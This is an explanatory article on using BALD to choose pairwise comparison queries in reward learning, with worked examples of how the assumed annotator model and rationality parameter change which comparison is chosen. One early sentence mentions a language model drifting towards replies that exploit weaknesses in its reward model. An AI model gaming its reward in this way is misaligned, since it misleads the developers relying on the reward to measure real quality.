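# Choosing comparison queries with BALD in reward learning, and what a wrong model of the annotator does to the choice

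## What is learned from pairwise comparisons, and why choose which ones to ask?

Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD) is a rule for choosing which question to ask a person next. In reward learning, each question asks an annotator to compare two options, such as two chatbot replies or two paths for a robot arm, and say which is better. A program uses the answers to fit a reward model, a function that scores each option and is meant to match what people prefer. BALD picks the comparison whose answer should most reduce the program's uncertainty about that function. This calculation requires an assumption about how people answer, and the program uses the same assumption when it fits the reward model to the answers.

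A reward model is useful when nobody can write the goal down as a formula or has time to grade every output. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual method for language models. Developers train a model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce replies that score well. Newer systems add a stage in which an automatic check supplies the reward, for tasks where such a check exists, but still rely on preferences for style and qualities that are hard to measure. Errors in the reward model's scores matter because the language model is trained to raise those scores. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a statistical survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warn that the language model can drift towards replies that exploit weaknesses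 in the reward model without being any better.

### Why people compare, and what the answers cost

In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024) observe that a person cannot reliably give a numerical score to a single robot trajectory, the sequence of states and actions that makes up one movement. So they ask which of two trajectories the person prefers.

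The cleanest test of comparisons against scores is *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), in which 15 specialists judged 150 Chinese paintings, with five specialists assigned to each category of 50. They first scored the paintings from 1 to 5 and then, after a two-day break, compared them in pairs. The specialists' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, though not all of them judged the same paintings, and their shares of extreme scores ranged from 10% to 81%. Their rankings agreed more when based on comparisons, with a Kendall's W (a measure of agreement between 0 and 1) of 0.795, against 0.697 for scores. Comparisons still produced better agreement when the researchers equalised the number of judgements. However, comparisons do not supply an absolute scale, so a preference for A over B does not show whether both are bad.

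A much smaller study found similar results. Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, asked eight people which of two captions fitted an image better. On average, any two annotators agreed on 95% of the questions. That figure makes the method look better than it is, because most of the pairs had a large gap in quality; on closer pairs, agreement fell to 90%. Comparing was also only slightly faster than scoring, at about 9.5 seconds a question against 10.2.

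Comparing long texts takes more time and costs more money. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took 419 seconds, about seven minutes, simply to choose between two long replies to a hard question. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of reward models, reports 10 seconds to 5 minutes and $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. Fewer than 20 trained annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week, and the work took roughly nine months.

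*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of a human-labelled example at $1.30 to $1.55, and of one that language models write and label at one to two cents. Its results suggest using only synthetic data when the budget is small. On helpfulness tasks, synthetic data matched or beat human data at every budget where the study tested both. Human data overtook it only with $13,000 to spend, and then only for two of the three language models. On summarisation, human data never overtook it. But the human answers were taken in bulk from existing datasets, so the experiment doesn't show how far the same money would go if someone chose the questions.

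N options make N(N−1)/2 pairs, which soon become too many for any budget. Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* about school essays, which teachers can compare instead of marking. Fifty paintings make 1,225 pairs. Zhao and colleagues asked about only 612 of them in each category, but the comparisons still took 108 expert-hours, against 7 for the scores. When they used an AI model's judgements in place of the experts', a random half of the pairs gave almost the same ranking as the full set, with a rank correlation of 0.986, so the other half added very little. This result is also a caution about clever selection, because random choice already did very well on that task.

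### From a reward to an answer

A query q is a pair of options, A and B, that an annotator compares. The reward model has parameters θ. In the simple version that Biyik and colleagues use, the reward is a weighted sum of measured features of the trajectory, and θ is the list of weights. The margin Δ is the reward of A minus the reward of B under a given θ.

A response model gives the probability of each answer to a query, again for a given θ. The standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952:

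P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ))

The rationality parameter β sets how reliably answers follow the margin. With β = 1, the probability of choosing the higher-reward option rises from 0.50 at a margin of 0 to 0.62 at a margin of 0.5 and 0.98 at a margin of 4, so annotators who follow the formula err often on near-ties and rarely on lopsided pairs. At β = 0 every answer is a coin flip, and as β goes to infinity the errors disappear. Many papers leave β out, which amounts to setting it to 1. Liu and colleagues describe others that give each annotator a separate β as a measure of reliability.

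Only differences in reward enter the formula, so adding ten points to every option does not change the probabilities. Doubling every reward and halving β also leaves them unchanged, so a value of β has no meaning until some convention limits the size of the rewards. Biyik and colleagues do this by capping the length of the weight vector at 1.

The learner, meaning the program that fits the reward model, keeps a probability distribution over all possible values of θ rather than a single estimate. This distribution is called the prior before any answers come in and the posterior afterwards. The learner uses Bayes' rule to update it after each answer. It multiplies the current probability of each θ by the probability that the response model gives to that answer under that θ, then rescales the results so that they total 1.

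Suppose θ has only two possible values, θ₁ and θ₂, which are equally likely, and a query has margin 4 under θ₁ and margin 0 under θ₂. If the annotator picks A, which has probability 0.98 under θ₁ and 0.50 under θ₂, the posterior probability of θ₁ rises to 0.98/(0.98 + 0.50), or 0.66. If the annotator picks B, it falls to 0.018/(0.018 + 0.50), or 0.03.

Entropy measures how uncertain a distribution is. For two outcomes with probabilities p and 1 − p it equals −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads 98 times in 100 has 0.14. In the example the learner starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about θ. It has 0.92 bits left if the answer is A and 0.22 if the answer is B.

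A comparison has two possible answers, so an answer can carry at most one bit of information. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, give this limit as the reason that learning a reward model from preferences can take thousands of questions. Most answers carry less than a bit. For example, Minni and colleagues asked eight participants to compare a caption that earlier raters had scored 5.0 with one they had scored 1.0, and all eight chose the better one. That answer was easy to predict, and a learner that already predicted it would have gained almost nothing by asking.

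### The loop, and where the assumption enters

Active learning turns this into a cycle, which runs until the budget is gone:

1. The learner draws a pool of candidate queries.
2. It scores each candidate by how much the answer should reduce the entropy of the posterior. Under BALD this expected reduction is the score.
3. It puts the highest-scoring query to the annotator.
4. The annotator answers, and the learner records the answer.
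5. The learner updates the posterior by Bayes' rule and returns to step 1.

The pool is usually a small sample of the possible comparisons. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) set aside 30,000 simulated robot trajectories for training, enough for about 450 million pairs. The loop also optimizes only the next query. Biyik and colleagues point out that finding the best sequence of queries is NP-hard, which makes it impractical for all but tiny problems, and they report that the greedy version works well. They propose asking queries in batches, partly because participants in an earlier study had complained about waiting while the program recomputed. With batches, however, the program cannot use the answers to earlier queries to choose later ones in the same batch.

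In step 2, before anyone has answered, the learner computes how likely each answer is and what posterior would follow from it. Both calculations use R, the response model that the learner's designers assumed. In step 5, the learner uses R again to update its beliefs from the recorded answer. The annotator's real behaviour, R*, acts only at step 4. In the equations of Biyik and colleagues, the probability of an answer given the weights appears both in the update and in the formula that selects the query. Ijju (2023), in *A Markovian Formalism for Active Querying*, treats the probabilities of human responses as a separate component of any querying system, and remarks that most of the literature models them with Boltzmann rationality, which for two options is the Bradley–Terry model.

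An error in R can distort both the conclusions the learner draws and the evidence it collects. If R had β = 0.25 instead of 1 in the two-value example, a margin of 4 would give a probability of 0.73, and the posterior for θ₁ after the same answer, A, would be 0.59 instead of 0.66. The query's score at step 2 would also change, so the learner might have chosen a different query.

### A wrong R, a poor prior and a reward that is too simple

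Learning can go badly for other reasons that look much the same from outside. For example, the prior can be poor even when R is exactly right. Merker and colleagues simulated such a case. A robot arm first learned from ten demonstrations by a simulated teacher who neglected one or two relevant features, such as the distance between a coffee cup and a person. The demonstrations left a misleading distribution over θ, which then served as the prior for the comparisons. The simulated teacher answered the comparisons according to the response model that the learner assumed, so R and R* matched, but the early queries were still spent correcting the prior. A better prior, flat on the neglected features and close to zero on irrelevant ones, raised the reward recovered by 13.0% after five queries and 11.3% after ten, averaged over 20 configurations. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four queries in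 one configuration. As long as the prior gives the true θ some probability, enough informative answers that follow R will outweigh it.

More answers do not help if the reward function cannot express what people care about. If the features omit the distance to the person, two trajectories that differ only in that distance have margin 0 under every θ. R then gives each trajectory a probability of 1/2, however many answers it receives, while the annotator always picks the safer one. Fixing this requires adding the missing feature. Merker and colleagues mention that some robots can at least flag human input that no reward function they can represent explains.

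If the response model is wrong, knowing the true rewards would not correct it. Suppose an annotator answers at random one time in ten and otherwise follows Bradley–Terry with β = 1. At a margin of 4, this annotator picks the better option 93% of the time, while the formula predicts 98%. Lowering β can correct the prediction at that margin, but it makes predictions at other margins less accurate.

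*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) works out when real answer probabilities can fit the Bradley–Terry model. They can fit only if every option can be given a positive number such that the odds of choosing A over B equal A's number divided by B's. Circular preferences break this condition. If people choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each 60% of the time, then at β = 1 each margin has to be about 0.41, yet the three margins must add up to zero. No reward function can meet both requirements, however rich it is. The paper also describes how to guarantee the fit by drawing the winning and losing responses independently from separate "good" and "bad" generators. A developer who synthesises the data can do this, but a learner that uses BALD with human annotators cannot, because it supplies both options and a person decides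 which one wins.

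## How does BALD score a comparison?

The idea behind the BALD score comes from statistics. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, built on Shannon's work to measure how much an experimenter can learn about an unknown parameter from an experiment, given their prior beliefs. In reward learning, the experiment is a query, its result is an answer, and the unknown parameter is θ.

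### From uncertainty about θ to uncertainty about the answer

Write y for the answer and D for all the queries and answers so far. The expected reduction in entropy is then:

score(q) = H[θ | D] − E_y H[θ | y, q, D]

E_y averages over the two possible answers, weighting each by the probability the learner gives it. In the two-value example above, the uncertainty starts at 1 bit and the expected remaining uncertainty is 0.741 × 0.922 + 0.259 × 0.218 = 0.740 bits, so the query scores 0.260 bits.

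This calculation is easy when θ has only two possible values, but otherwise it takes a lot of computation, because it needs a new posterior for each possible answer to each candidate query. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) chose robot queries in simulation from a list of 500,000. Scoring that list this way would take a million posterior updates for every question. The entropy of each posterior is also hard to compute, because a grid over θ grows exponentially with the number of parameters, and estimates from samples tend to be biased.

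Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, avoid both problems by rearranging the formula. The derivation takes three steps:

1. Entropy is the average of −log p, so the score equals the average, over θ and y, of log [p(θ | y, q, D) / p(θ | D)].
2. Bayes' rule says that p(θ | y, q, D) = p(y | q, θ) p(θ | D) / p(y | q, D). The ratio in step 1 is therefore equal to p(y | q, θ) / p(y | q, D).
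3. Taking the average of the logarithm of this new ratio gives a difference between two entropies of the answer:

score(q) = H[y | q, D] − E_θ H[y | q, θ]

H[y | q, D] is the predictive entropy, the learner's total uncertainty about the answer. E_θ H[y | q, θ] is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew θ, averaged over the posterior. We can call this second term the "expected noise", because it comes from the annotator's unreliability. The BALD score is the predictive entropy minus the expected noise.

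Both versions of the formula give the mutual information between the answer and θ, but the rearranged version needs only the posterior the learner already has. The entropy of a two-way answer depends on a single probability, however many parameters θ contains. That probability comes from the assumed response model R, either at a given θ or averaged over the posterior.

In this version, a query scores highly when the learner cannot predict the answer but each plausible θ predicts it confidently. This can happen only if those values of θ disagree, hence the name BALD, short for Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement.

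### One example in full

Suppose two features, accuracy and brevity, describe each chatbot reply. The learner considers two hypotheses equally likely, θ₁ = (1, 0), under which only accuracy counts, and θ₂ = (0, 1), under which only brevity counts. It can ask one of two queries. In query A, the first reply scores 0.5 higher than the second on accuracy and 0.5 lower on brevity, a feature difference of (0.5, −0.5). In query B, the first reply scores 4 higher on accuracy and the same on brevity, a difference of (4, 0). The annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1.

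For query A the margin is 0.5 under θ₁ and −0.5 under θ₂.

- Probability of choosing the first reply: 1/(1 + e^−0.5) = 0.622 under θ₁, and 0.378 under θ₂.
- Average probability: 0.500, so the predictive entropy is 1.000 bit.
- Noise under either hypothesis: −0.622 log₂ 0.622 − 0.378 log₂ 0.378 = 0.956 bits.
- BALD score: 1.000 − 0.956 = 0.044 bits.

For query B the margin is 4 under θ₁ and 0 under θ₂.

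- Probability of choosing the first reply: 1/(1 + e^−4) = 0.982 under θ₁, and 0.500 under θ₂.
- Average probability: 0.741, so the predictive entropy is −0.741 log₂ 0.741 − 0.259 log₂ 0.259 = 0.825 bits.
- Noise: 0.130 bits under θ₁ and 1.000 under θ₂, which average 0.565.
- BALD score: 0.825 − 0.565 = 0.260 bits.

Query B is the query from the earlier two-value example, and its score matches the 0.260 computed from the entropies of θ.

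Uncertainty sampling, which picks the query with the highest predictive entropy, would choose A. BALD chooses B, whose score is almost six times as high. Query A is close to a coin flip under both hypotheses, so its answer gives little evidence about which one is true. The learner would have to ask A at least six times to expect as much information as it would from asking B once. These figures hold for β = 1, and a high enough β reverses the order of the two scores.

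B is the better choice even for a learner that only needs to know which reply is better in A. This holds even though the hypotheses imply opposite preferences in A, while in B the replies are tied under θ₂. The learner would pick the better reply in A 62% of the time after asking A and 74% of the time after asking B, because B reveals more about θ, which determines which reply in A is better.

Two more queries show how much the predictive entropy can hide:

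| Query | Feature difference | P(first) under θ₁ | P(first) under θ₂ | Predictive entropy | Expected noise | BALD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.622 | 0.378 | 1.000 | 0.956 | 0.044 |
| B | (4, 0) | 0.982 | 0.500 | 0.825 | 0.565 | 0.260 |
| Large trade-off | (4, −4) | 0.982 | 0.018 | 1.000 | 0.130 | 0.870 |
| Identical replies | (0, 0) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

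Uncertainty sampling cannot distinguish the large trade-off, which almost settles the matter in one answer, from a comparison of a reply with itself.

### Uncertainty sampling, volume removal and committees

Dropping the expected noise is harmless when every measurement is equally noisy, because the expected noise is then the same for every candidate and does not affect the ranking. Houlsby and colleagues trace the practice to maximum entropy sampling, a method for regression problems of this kind. In comparisons, the noise depends on the margin, and near-ties are the noisiest queries. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) make the same point in *Active Inverse Reward Design* about queries in which a designer chooses between candidate reward functions. Predictive entropy favours the queries to which the designer's answers are noisy. They used the full score instead, and it clearly beat random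 queries in tests with simulated designers. The advantage grew as learning went on, probably because a random query is unlikely to reduce the little uncertainty that remains.

Real preference data can be noisy enough for this to matter. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) tested uncertainty sampling on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. It reports that the noise varied a great deal between pairs and was often large enough to obscure the model's epistemic uncertainty.

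Volume removal, once a popular rule in robotics, has the same weakness. It picks the query whose answer is expected to eliminate the most parameter space. For two options, Bıyık and colleagues' formula for it depends only on the average probability of each answer and is best when that average is one half, so it ranks queries exactly as uncertainty sampling does. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) also describes it as favouring questions whose answers are equally likely. Bıyık and colleagues prove that showing the same trajectory twice is an optimal query under this rule. They suggest that the rule has worked in practice only because the optimizer usually gets stuck on another query first. Their example of a less extreme failure is a robot that has to learn how fast to move, anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second, and asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1.

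One study compared volume removal with information gain, another name for the BALD score. With 100 simulated users on each of four tasks, information gain learned faster on all four. The users also gave fewer wrong answers than under volume removal, though only slightly fewer than with random queries. The researchers then recruited 15 people for two simulated tasks and 12 for a real robot arm, and asked each person 15 questions from each method in random order. People found the information-gain questions easier in every task. In the two simulations, they also saw the behaviour learned by each method and preferred the one from information gain. The study with people had no random baseline, so it shows that BALD beats volume removal, which favours near-ties, but not that it beats random queries.

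Query by committee is closer to BALD. The learner draws several values of θ that fit the answers so far, uses each to predict the winner of every candidate query, and asks the query on which the predictions split most evenly. In the example, a committee of θ₁ and θ₂ splits evenly on A. On B, θ₁ predicts the first reply, while under θ₂ the two replies are equally likely to win, so B can never score higher than A. Votes record only the predicted winner, so probabilities of 0.622 and 0.982 count the same. Houlsby and colleagues describe BALD with a sampled posterior as query by committee with a disagreement measure that uses the probabilities themselves.

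### Computing the score

The 2011 method uses a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole functions, in which the rewards of any set of options have a joint Gaussian distribution. A kernel k(u, v) sets the covariance between the rewards of options u and v, so that similar options receive similar rewards. The unknown θ is the reward function f itself rather than a list of weights. Because f has infinitely many dimensions, the entropy of θ is poorly defined, but the entropy of the answer is well defined.

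The response model is also slightly different. The annotator perceives each reward with some Gaussian error and chooses the option that seems better, which gives

P(u chosen over v) = Φ( (f(u) − f(v)) / (√2 σ_noise) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. This is the probit model. Its curve is close in shape to Bradley–Terry's, and a larger σ_noise plays the part of a smaller β. Houlsby and colleagues rescale f so that √2 σ_noise = 1.

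Only the margin f(u) − f(v) matters, and the margin is itself a Gaussian process whenever f is one. The covariance between the margins of two queries is

k_pref((u₁, v₁), (u₂, v₂)) = k(u₁, u₂) + k(v₁, v₂) − k(u₁, v₂) − k(v₁, u₂)

Houlsby and colleagues call this a preference kernel. It lets any Gaussian process method for classifying single items also compare pairs. Swapping the options in a query flips the sign of its margin, as it should. If the two options are nearly identical, the four terms almost cancel and the margin has almost no variance. The margin is then almost certain to be close to zero before the annotator answers, so the query scores close to zero.

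Suppose that the posterior for a query's margin is approximately Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ². The score then has a closed form, in bits:

score ≈ h( Φ( μ / √(σ² + 1) ) ) − C exp( −μ² / (2(σ² + C²)) ) / √(σ² + C²)

Here h is the entropy of a two-way answer and C = √(π ln 2 / 2), about 1.04. At μ = 0 the predictive entropy is 1 bit for any σ, but the score rises from 0.005 at σ = 0.1 to 0.28 at σ = 1 and 0.67 at σ = 3. If σ stays at 1 and μ moves from 0 to 2, the score falls from 0.28 to 0.12, because the learner can already guess the answer fairly well.

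The formula uses two approximations. Houlsby and colleagues measured how much information each one loses on a cancer dataset by comparing the queries that the approximate score chose with the best ones according to extensive simulation. Replacing the exact noise term with the exponential lost only 0.16% of the available information. Approximating the posterior by a Gaussian lost more, about 7.5% with expectation propagation and over 40% with the cruder Laplace approximation.

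Most recent work skips the closed form and uses samples. The learner draws M values of θ from the posterior and computes, for each one, the probability pᵢ that the annotator chooses the first option. With p̄ as the average of these probabilities, the estimate is

score ≈ h(p̄) − (1/M) Σ h(pᵢ)

The two-hypothesis example is this formula with M = 2. The formula works with any response model that gives the probabilities, including Bradley–Terry. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) draws 200 samples by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits each θ in proportion to its posterior probability, and uses 50 of them for each score. The estimate is slightly too low, by about one part in M when the disagreement is small, but this affects all candidates about equally and hardly changes their order. Neural reward models require cruder sampling methods, and Zhou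 and Biyik find that BALD's advantage over random queries depends on which method the learner uses.

When the pᵢ stay close to their average, the score is roughly their variance divided by 2 ln 2 · p̄(1 − p̄). For query A this gives 0.043, against an exact value of 0.044. At β = 1 the same quantity is roughly p̄(1 − p̄) times the variance of the margin, divided by 2 ln 2. This fits Liu and colleagues' description of an informative comparison, which has a large difference in features and an answer probability not too close to 0 or 1. A large difference in features helps because it magnifies any remaining uncertainty about the weights.

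### How well it worked

Houlsby and colleagues tested BALD against random selection, maximum entropy sampling, query by committee and several other methods. They used three artificial classification problems, eight standard classification datasets and three preference tasks. The preference tasks came from regression datasets, in which each item has a numerical target, rather than from preferences expressed by people.

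One artificial problem had a block of randomly labelled points on the boundary between the two classes. Maximum entropy sampling did badly on it because points with random labels always look uncertain. Query by committee also did badly, but BALD avoided the block. On an artificial problem without noise, and on many of the real datasets, maximum entropy sampling did as well as BALD. Houlsby and colleagues conclude that those real datasets were mostly free of noise. Subtracting the expected noise therefore helps only when the noise varies from query to query.

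In the classification experiments, every other method needed more labels on average than BALD to reach 97.5% of the performance available from the whole pool. The closest was a method that directly minimises expected classification errors, which needed a median of 1.4 extra labels. It took much longer to run and could see the test inputs, which BALD could not.

BALD sometimes did poorly on the first few points, and Houlsby and colleagues single out one of the preference tasks as a case of this. They kept the settings of the Gaussian process, such as how quickly the reward can change between similar items, fixed throughout. With very little data, the model may have overfitted and led BALD to choose unusual queries. They recommend choosing the first few queries at random and then tuning the settings.

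Simulations with a known θ support the claim that BALD finds θ quickly. In *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning*, Ozaki, Ishikawa and colleagues (2023) simulated a decision maker who trades off up to ten objectives. Each round contained one comparison and one question about which objective most needed improving. Over ten runs, queries chosen by mutual information brought the estimated weights closer to the true ones, on average, than random queries did.

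The results with human annotators are less favourable. *Active preference learning for ordering items in- and out-of-sample* (Bergström, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2024) compared BALD with random queries and a new selection rule on three collections of human comparisons, which covered the clarity of 100 images, the negativity of 935 political advertisements and the apparent age of 6,072 people in photographs. The learner could choose only comparisons that people had already made, and was tested on how well it predicted a held-out tenth of them. With a reward model that used only the items' features, BALD levelled off at a higher error than random queries. The gap was smaller when the model also gave each item its own parameter.

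The features in those collections could not support a fine ordering, so the reward model was part of the reason BALD levelled off. But BALD also levelled off in a simulation of ordering 200 chest X-rays by age, where the model was right and the answers followed Bradley–Terry exactly. It improved about as fast as the new rule at first, then fell behind. Bergström and colleagues think the most likely reason is that BALD avoids pairs with noisy answers, while a learner may need several comparisons of such a pair to get its order right.

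The approximation above supports that explanation. One version of Bergström and colleagues' rule picks the pair whose predicted probability has the highest variance across the posterior. BALD roughly divides that variance by p̄(1 − p̄), which is largest for near-ties, so it gives near-ties less weight than their rule does. That makes sense when the goal is to estimate θ, but they wanted a correct ordering, and much of the ordering error is in the close pairs.

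### What the score leaves out

The score covers only the next query, so choosing by it can miss the best sequence of queries. Bıyık and colleagues prove that selecting queries one at a time still gathers at least a share 1 − ε of the information in the best sequence if it uses log(1/ε) times as many queries. For a share of 95%, that means about three times as many.

Several queries together can be worth less than the sum of their scores. Query B is worth 0.260 bits, but asking it twice is worth 0.459 bits rather than 0.520, because the second answer partly repeats the first. A learner accounts for this overlap if it updates its posterior after each answer, but not if it fills a batch with the queries that score highest individually. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) attributes redundant batches of language-model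 comparisons to this problem.

The score also leaves out the cost of an answer. Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, observes that experiments are usually chosen to maximise information, with costs set aside, and that statisticians do not all agree on what counts as a valid measure of information. Costs can easily change the ranking. If query A took 10 seconds and query B took 5 minutes, the two ends of the range in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, A would yield about 0.26 bits per minute and B only 0.05. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a cost from each query's score and prove that the learner should stop when no query's score exceeds its cost. This requires someone to decide how many bits a minute of an annotator's time is worth.

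The most important thing BALD leaves out for reward learning is what the reward model will be used for. Lindley designed the measure for experiments that aim at knowledge of the world rather than at a decision, and BALD likewise counts all information about θ equally, whether or not it would change which reply the reward model prefers. In the two-hypothesis example, a query with a feature difference of (1, 3) has a margin of 1 under θ₁ and 3 under θ₂, so the first reply is better under both. BALD gives this query 0.072 bits, more than the 0.044 bits it gives query A. But if the only decision ahead is which reply to use in A, asking A leads to the right choice 62.2% of the time, compared with 61.1% for the other query.

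Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, show how large such losses can become for related rules designed to reduce the overall uncertainty about θ. They consider d pairs, each with its own parameter, where the true margin is 1 for every pair except one, whose margin is a small number ε. A rule that selects pairs only by how uncertain their margins are keeps choosing all of them almost equally often, long after most of the winners are clear, and needs on the order of d/ε² answers. Their own rule subtracts the size of the estimated margin from its uncertainty, so it stops selecting settled pairs and needs on the order of d + 1/ε² answers. With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 answers against 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. BALD, which they did not test, gives less weight to lopsided pairs, but its formula does not check whether the winner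 is already settled.

Houlsby and colleagues offer a partial remedy for designers who know which parameters matter. They divide θ into parameters of interest and nuisance parameters, and average over the nuisance parameters before computing the expected noise. A comparison whose answer reveals only nuisance parameters then scores zero. A designer who wants to go further and minimise the expected loss from wrong decisions must know what those decisions will be. The methods of this kind that they tested also needed a new posterior for every possible answer to every candidate, which the rearranged formula was meant to avoid.

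## How does the assumed response model change which comparison scores highest?

Two learners with the same posterior over θ and the same pool of queries can choose different queries because they assume different things about the annotator. These assumptions make up the response model R, which supplies every probability in the BALD score. To isolate the effect of R, we keep the posterior fixed and change only R, starting with the rationality parameter β.

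### When the learner already has a good idea of the margin

When the plausible values of θ give a query similar margins, the earlier approximation applies, and the score is about Var(p) / (2p(1 − p)) in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits), where p is the answer probability. The slope of the Bradley–Terry curve is βp(1 − p), so a small spread in the margin Δ produces a spread in p of

Var(p) ≈ β² p²(1 − p)² Var(Δ)

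and substituting this gives

score ≈ ½ β² p(1 − p) Var(Δ)

At β = 1, the approximation works well for query A. For query B, it gives 0.55 bits instead of 0.26 because the margin is either 4 or 0, a spread far too large for the approximation.

The factor β² multiplies every candidate's score equally, so it doesn't change their order. Among queries whose answers are close to even, the learner therefore picks the one with the most uncertain margin, whatever β is. The assumed noise level affects the ranking only through p(1 − p), which shrinks as the answer becomes more predictable.

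These two factors trade off against each other. Multiplying a query's feature difference by t, without changing its direction, multiplies the variance of the margin by t², but it also increases the average margin, which makes the answer easier to guess. The score is highest where βΔ is about 2.4, when the learner can already guess the answer with 92% confidence. Doubling β from 1 to 2 therefore halves the preferred margin from 2.4 to 1.2, so a learner that assumes a more careful annotator chooses comparisons between options closer in reward.

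The same trade-off appears in methods that are not described in terms of BALD. Many of these use Fisher information, which measures how sharply the answer probabilities change with the parameters. *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) shows that several of them approximate BALD or a closely related quantity. For language models, *Reviving The Classics* (2025) scores comparisons by the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, which also favours comparisons with large feature differences and hard-to-predict answers.

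According to the review *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), maximum difference sampling instead picks the pairs with the largest predicted reward gaps, on the assumption that they give more reliable supervision. Under Bradley–Terry, the annotator's answers on such pairs are more reliable, with an error rate of only 1 in 3,000 at a margin of 8. But p(1 − p) at that margin is about 0.1% of its value at a tie, so a learner that is already fairly sure of the gap learns almost nothing from the answer.

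### When the annotator is assumed never to err

As β goes to infinity, each θ with a positive margin predicts the first option with certainty, and each θ with a negative margin predicts the second. The expected noise disappears. The average probability p̄ becomes the share of the posterior that favours the first option, which we can call the posterior vote, and

score → h(posterior vote)

The score no longer depends on the size of the margins. A query that splits the posterior evenly scores a full bit, even if each half of the posterior favours its option by only a thousandth of a point.

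This is uncertainty sampling. Houlsby and colleagues note that BALD and maximum entropy sampling are equivalent when there is no observation noise. The one exception is when some θ gives the query a margin of exactly zero. The answer under that θ is then a coin flip at any β, and BALD still subtracts that noise. The replies in query B are tied under θ₂, so its limit is h(0.75) − 0.5, or 0.311 bits.

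### The same queries at different noise levels

The table gives exact scores, in bits, for the two-hypothesis example. Only β changes from row to row.

| β | Query A (0.5, −0.5) | Query B (4, 0) | Large trade-off (4, −4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.003 | 0.041 | 0.160 |
| 1 | 0.044 | 0.260 | 0.870 |
| 2 | 0.160 | 0.309 | 0.996 |
| 3 | 0.315 | 0.311 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 0.942 | 0.311 | 1.000 |
| ∞ | 1.000 | 0.311 | 1.000 |

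If the pool contains only A and B, the learner asks B at β = 1 and A at β = 10, and the scores cross just below β = 3. The replies and the learner's beliefs are the same in both cases. At high β, the large trade-off also loses most of its scoring advantage over A, although its margins are eight times as large as A's.

If a learner stops when no query is worth its cost, the size of the scores matters as well as their order. Suppose a query must score above 0.1 bits to be worth asking, and the choice is again between A and B. With β = 0.25 the learner asks nothing, with β = 1 it asks B, and with β = 10 it asks A.

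Since doubling the rewards has the same effect as doubling β, what matters is how the learner's uncertainty about the margin compares with the annotator's error in judging it. The probit closed form shows this well. Write V for the variance of the margin under the posterior and s for the standard deviation of the annotator's error. For a query with an average margin of zero,

score ≈ 1 − √( 1.09 / (1.09 + V/s²) )

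which depends only on the ratio V/s² and reaches 0.90 bits when the learner's uncertainty is ten times the annotator's error. Canal, Massimino and colleagues (2019), in *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons*, prove a related result for the logistic curve. When the two answers are equally likely, a lower bound on the score rises with the product of the posterior spread and a noise constant that plays the part of β. The bound reaches 1 bit as the product goes to infinity.

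Each answer tends to shrink the posterior's spread. A learner that assumes a high β may therefore start by choosing comparisons where the posterior is evenly split over which option is better, with little regard to how large the reward difference is. It may follow the small-spread formula only later, once the spread has shrunk.

Simulations by Jayasinghe and colleagues also suggest that no selection rule suits every noise level. A rule based on the entropy of each pair recovered rankings best at low to moderate noise. At the highest noise levels, a rule that selects comparisons likely to separate the items' estimated abilities produced better rankings. They aimed to recover a correct ranking rather than θ, but the pattern is consistent with the table, since entropy is a good guide to information only when answers are fairly reliable.

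### Changing the shape of the curve

β sets how steep the response curve is. Designers also choose its shape, usually between the logistic curve of Bradley–Terry and the probit curve. To compare them fairly, match their slopes at a margin of zero. With β = 1, the matching probit curve has s = 1.6. The two then agree closely on near-ties but differ in the tails:

| Margin | Error rate, logistic | Error rate, probit |
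|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 37.7% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| 8 | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 3.7 million |

The choice between the logistic and probit curves has little effect on which query scores highest. Query A scores 0.044 bits under both. Query B scores 0.260 under the logistic and 0.289 under the probit, which assumes a more reliable annotator at a margin of 4. When the spread is small, a query centred on a margin of 8 scores about 120 times as much under the logistic as under the probit, but such queries have tiny scores under either curve and rarely rank first. A rough conversion between the curves is therefore good enough for selection. *Feedback Coding for Active Learning* (2021) multiplies the margin by a constant, then applies Houlsby and colleagues' probit formula to logistic answers. The curves' tails matter much more when the learner has to update on an unexpected answer.

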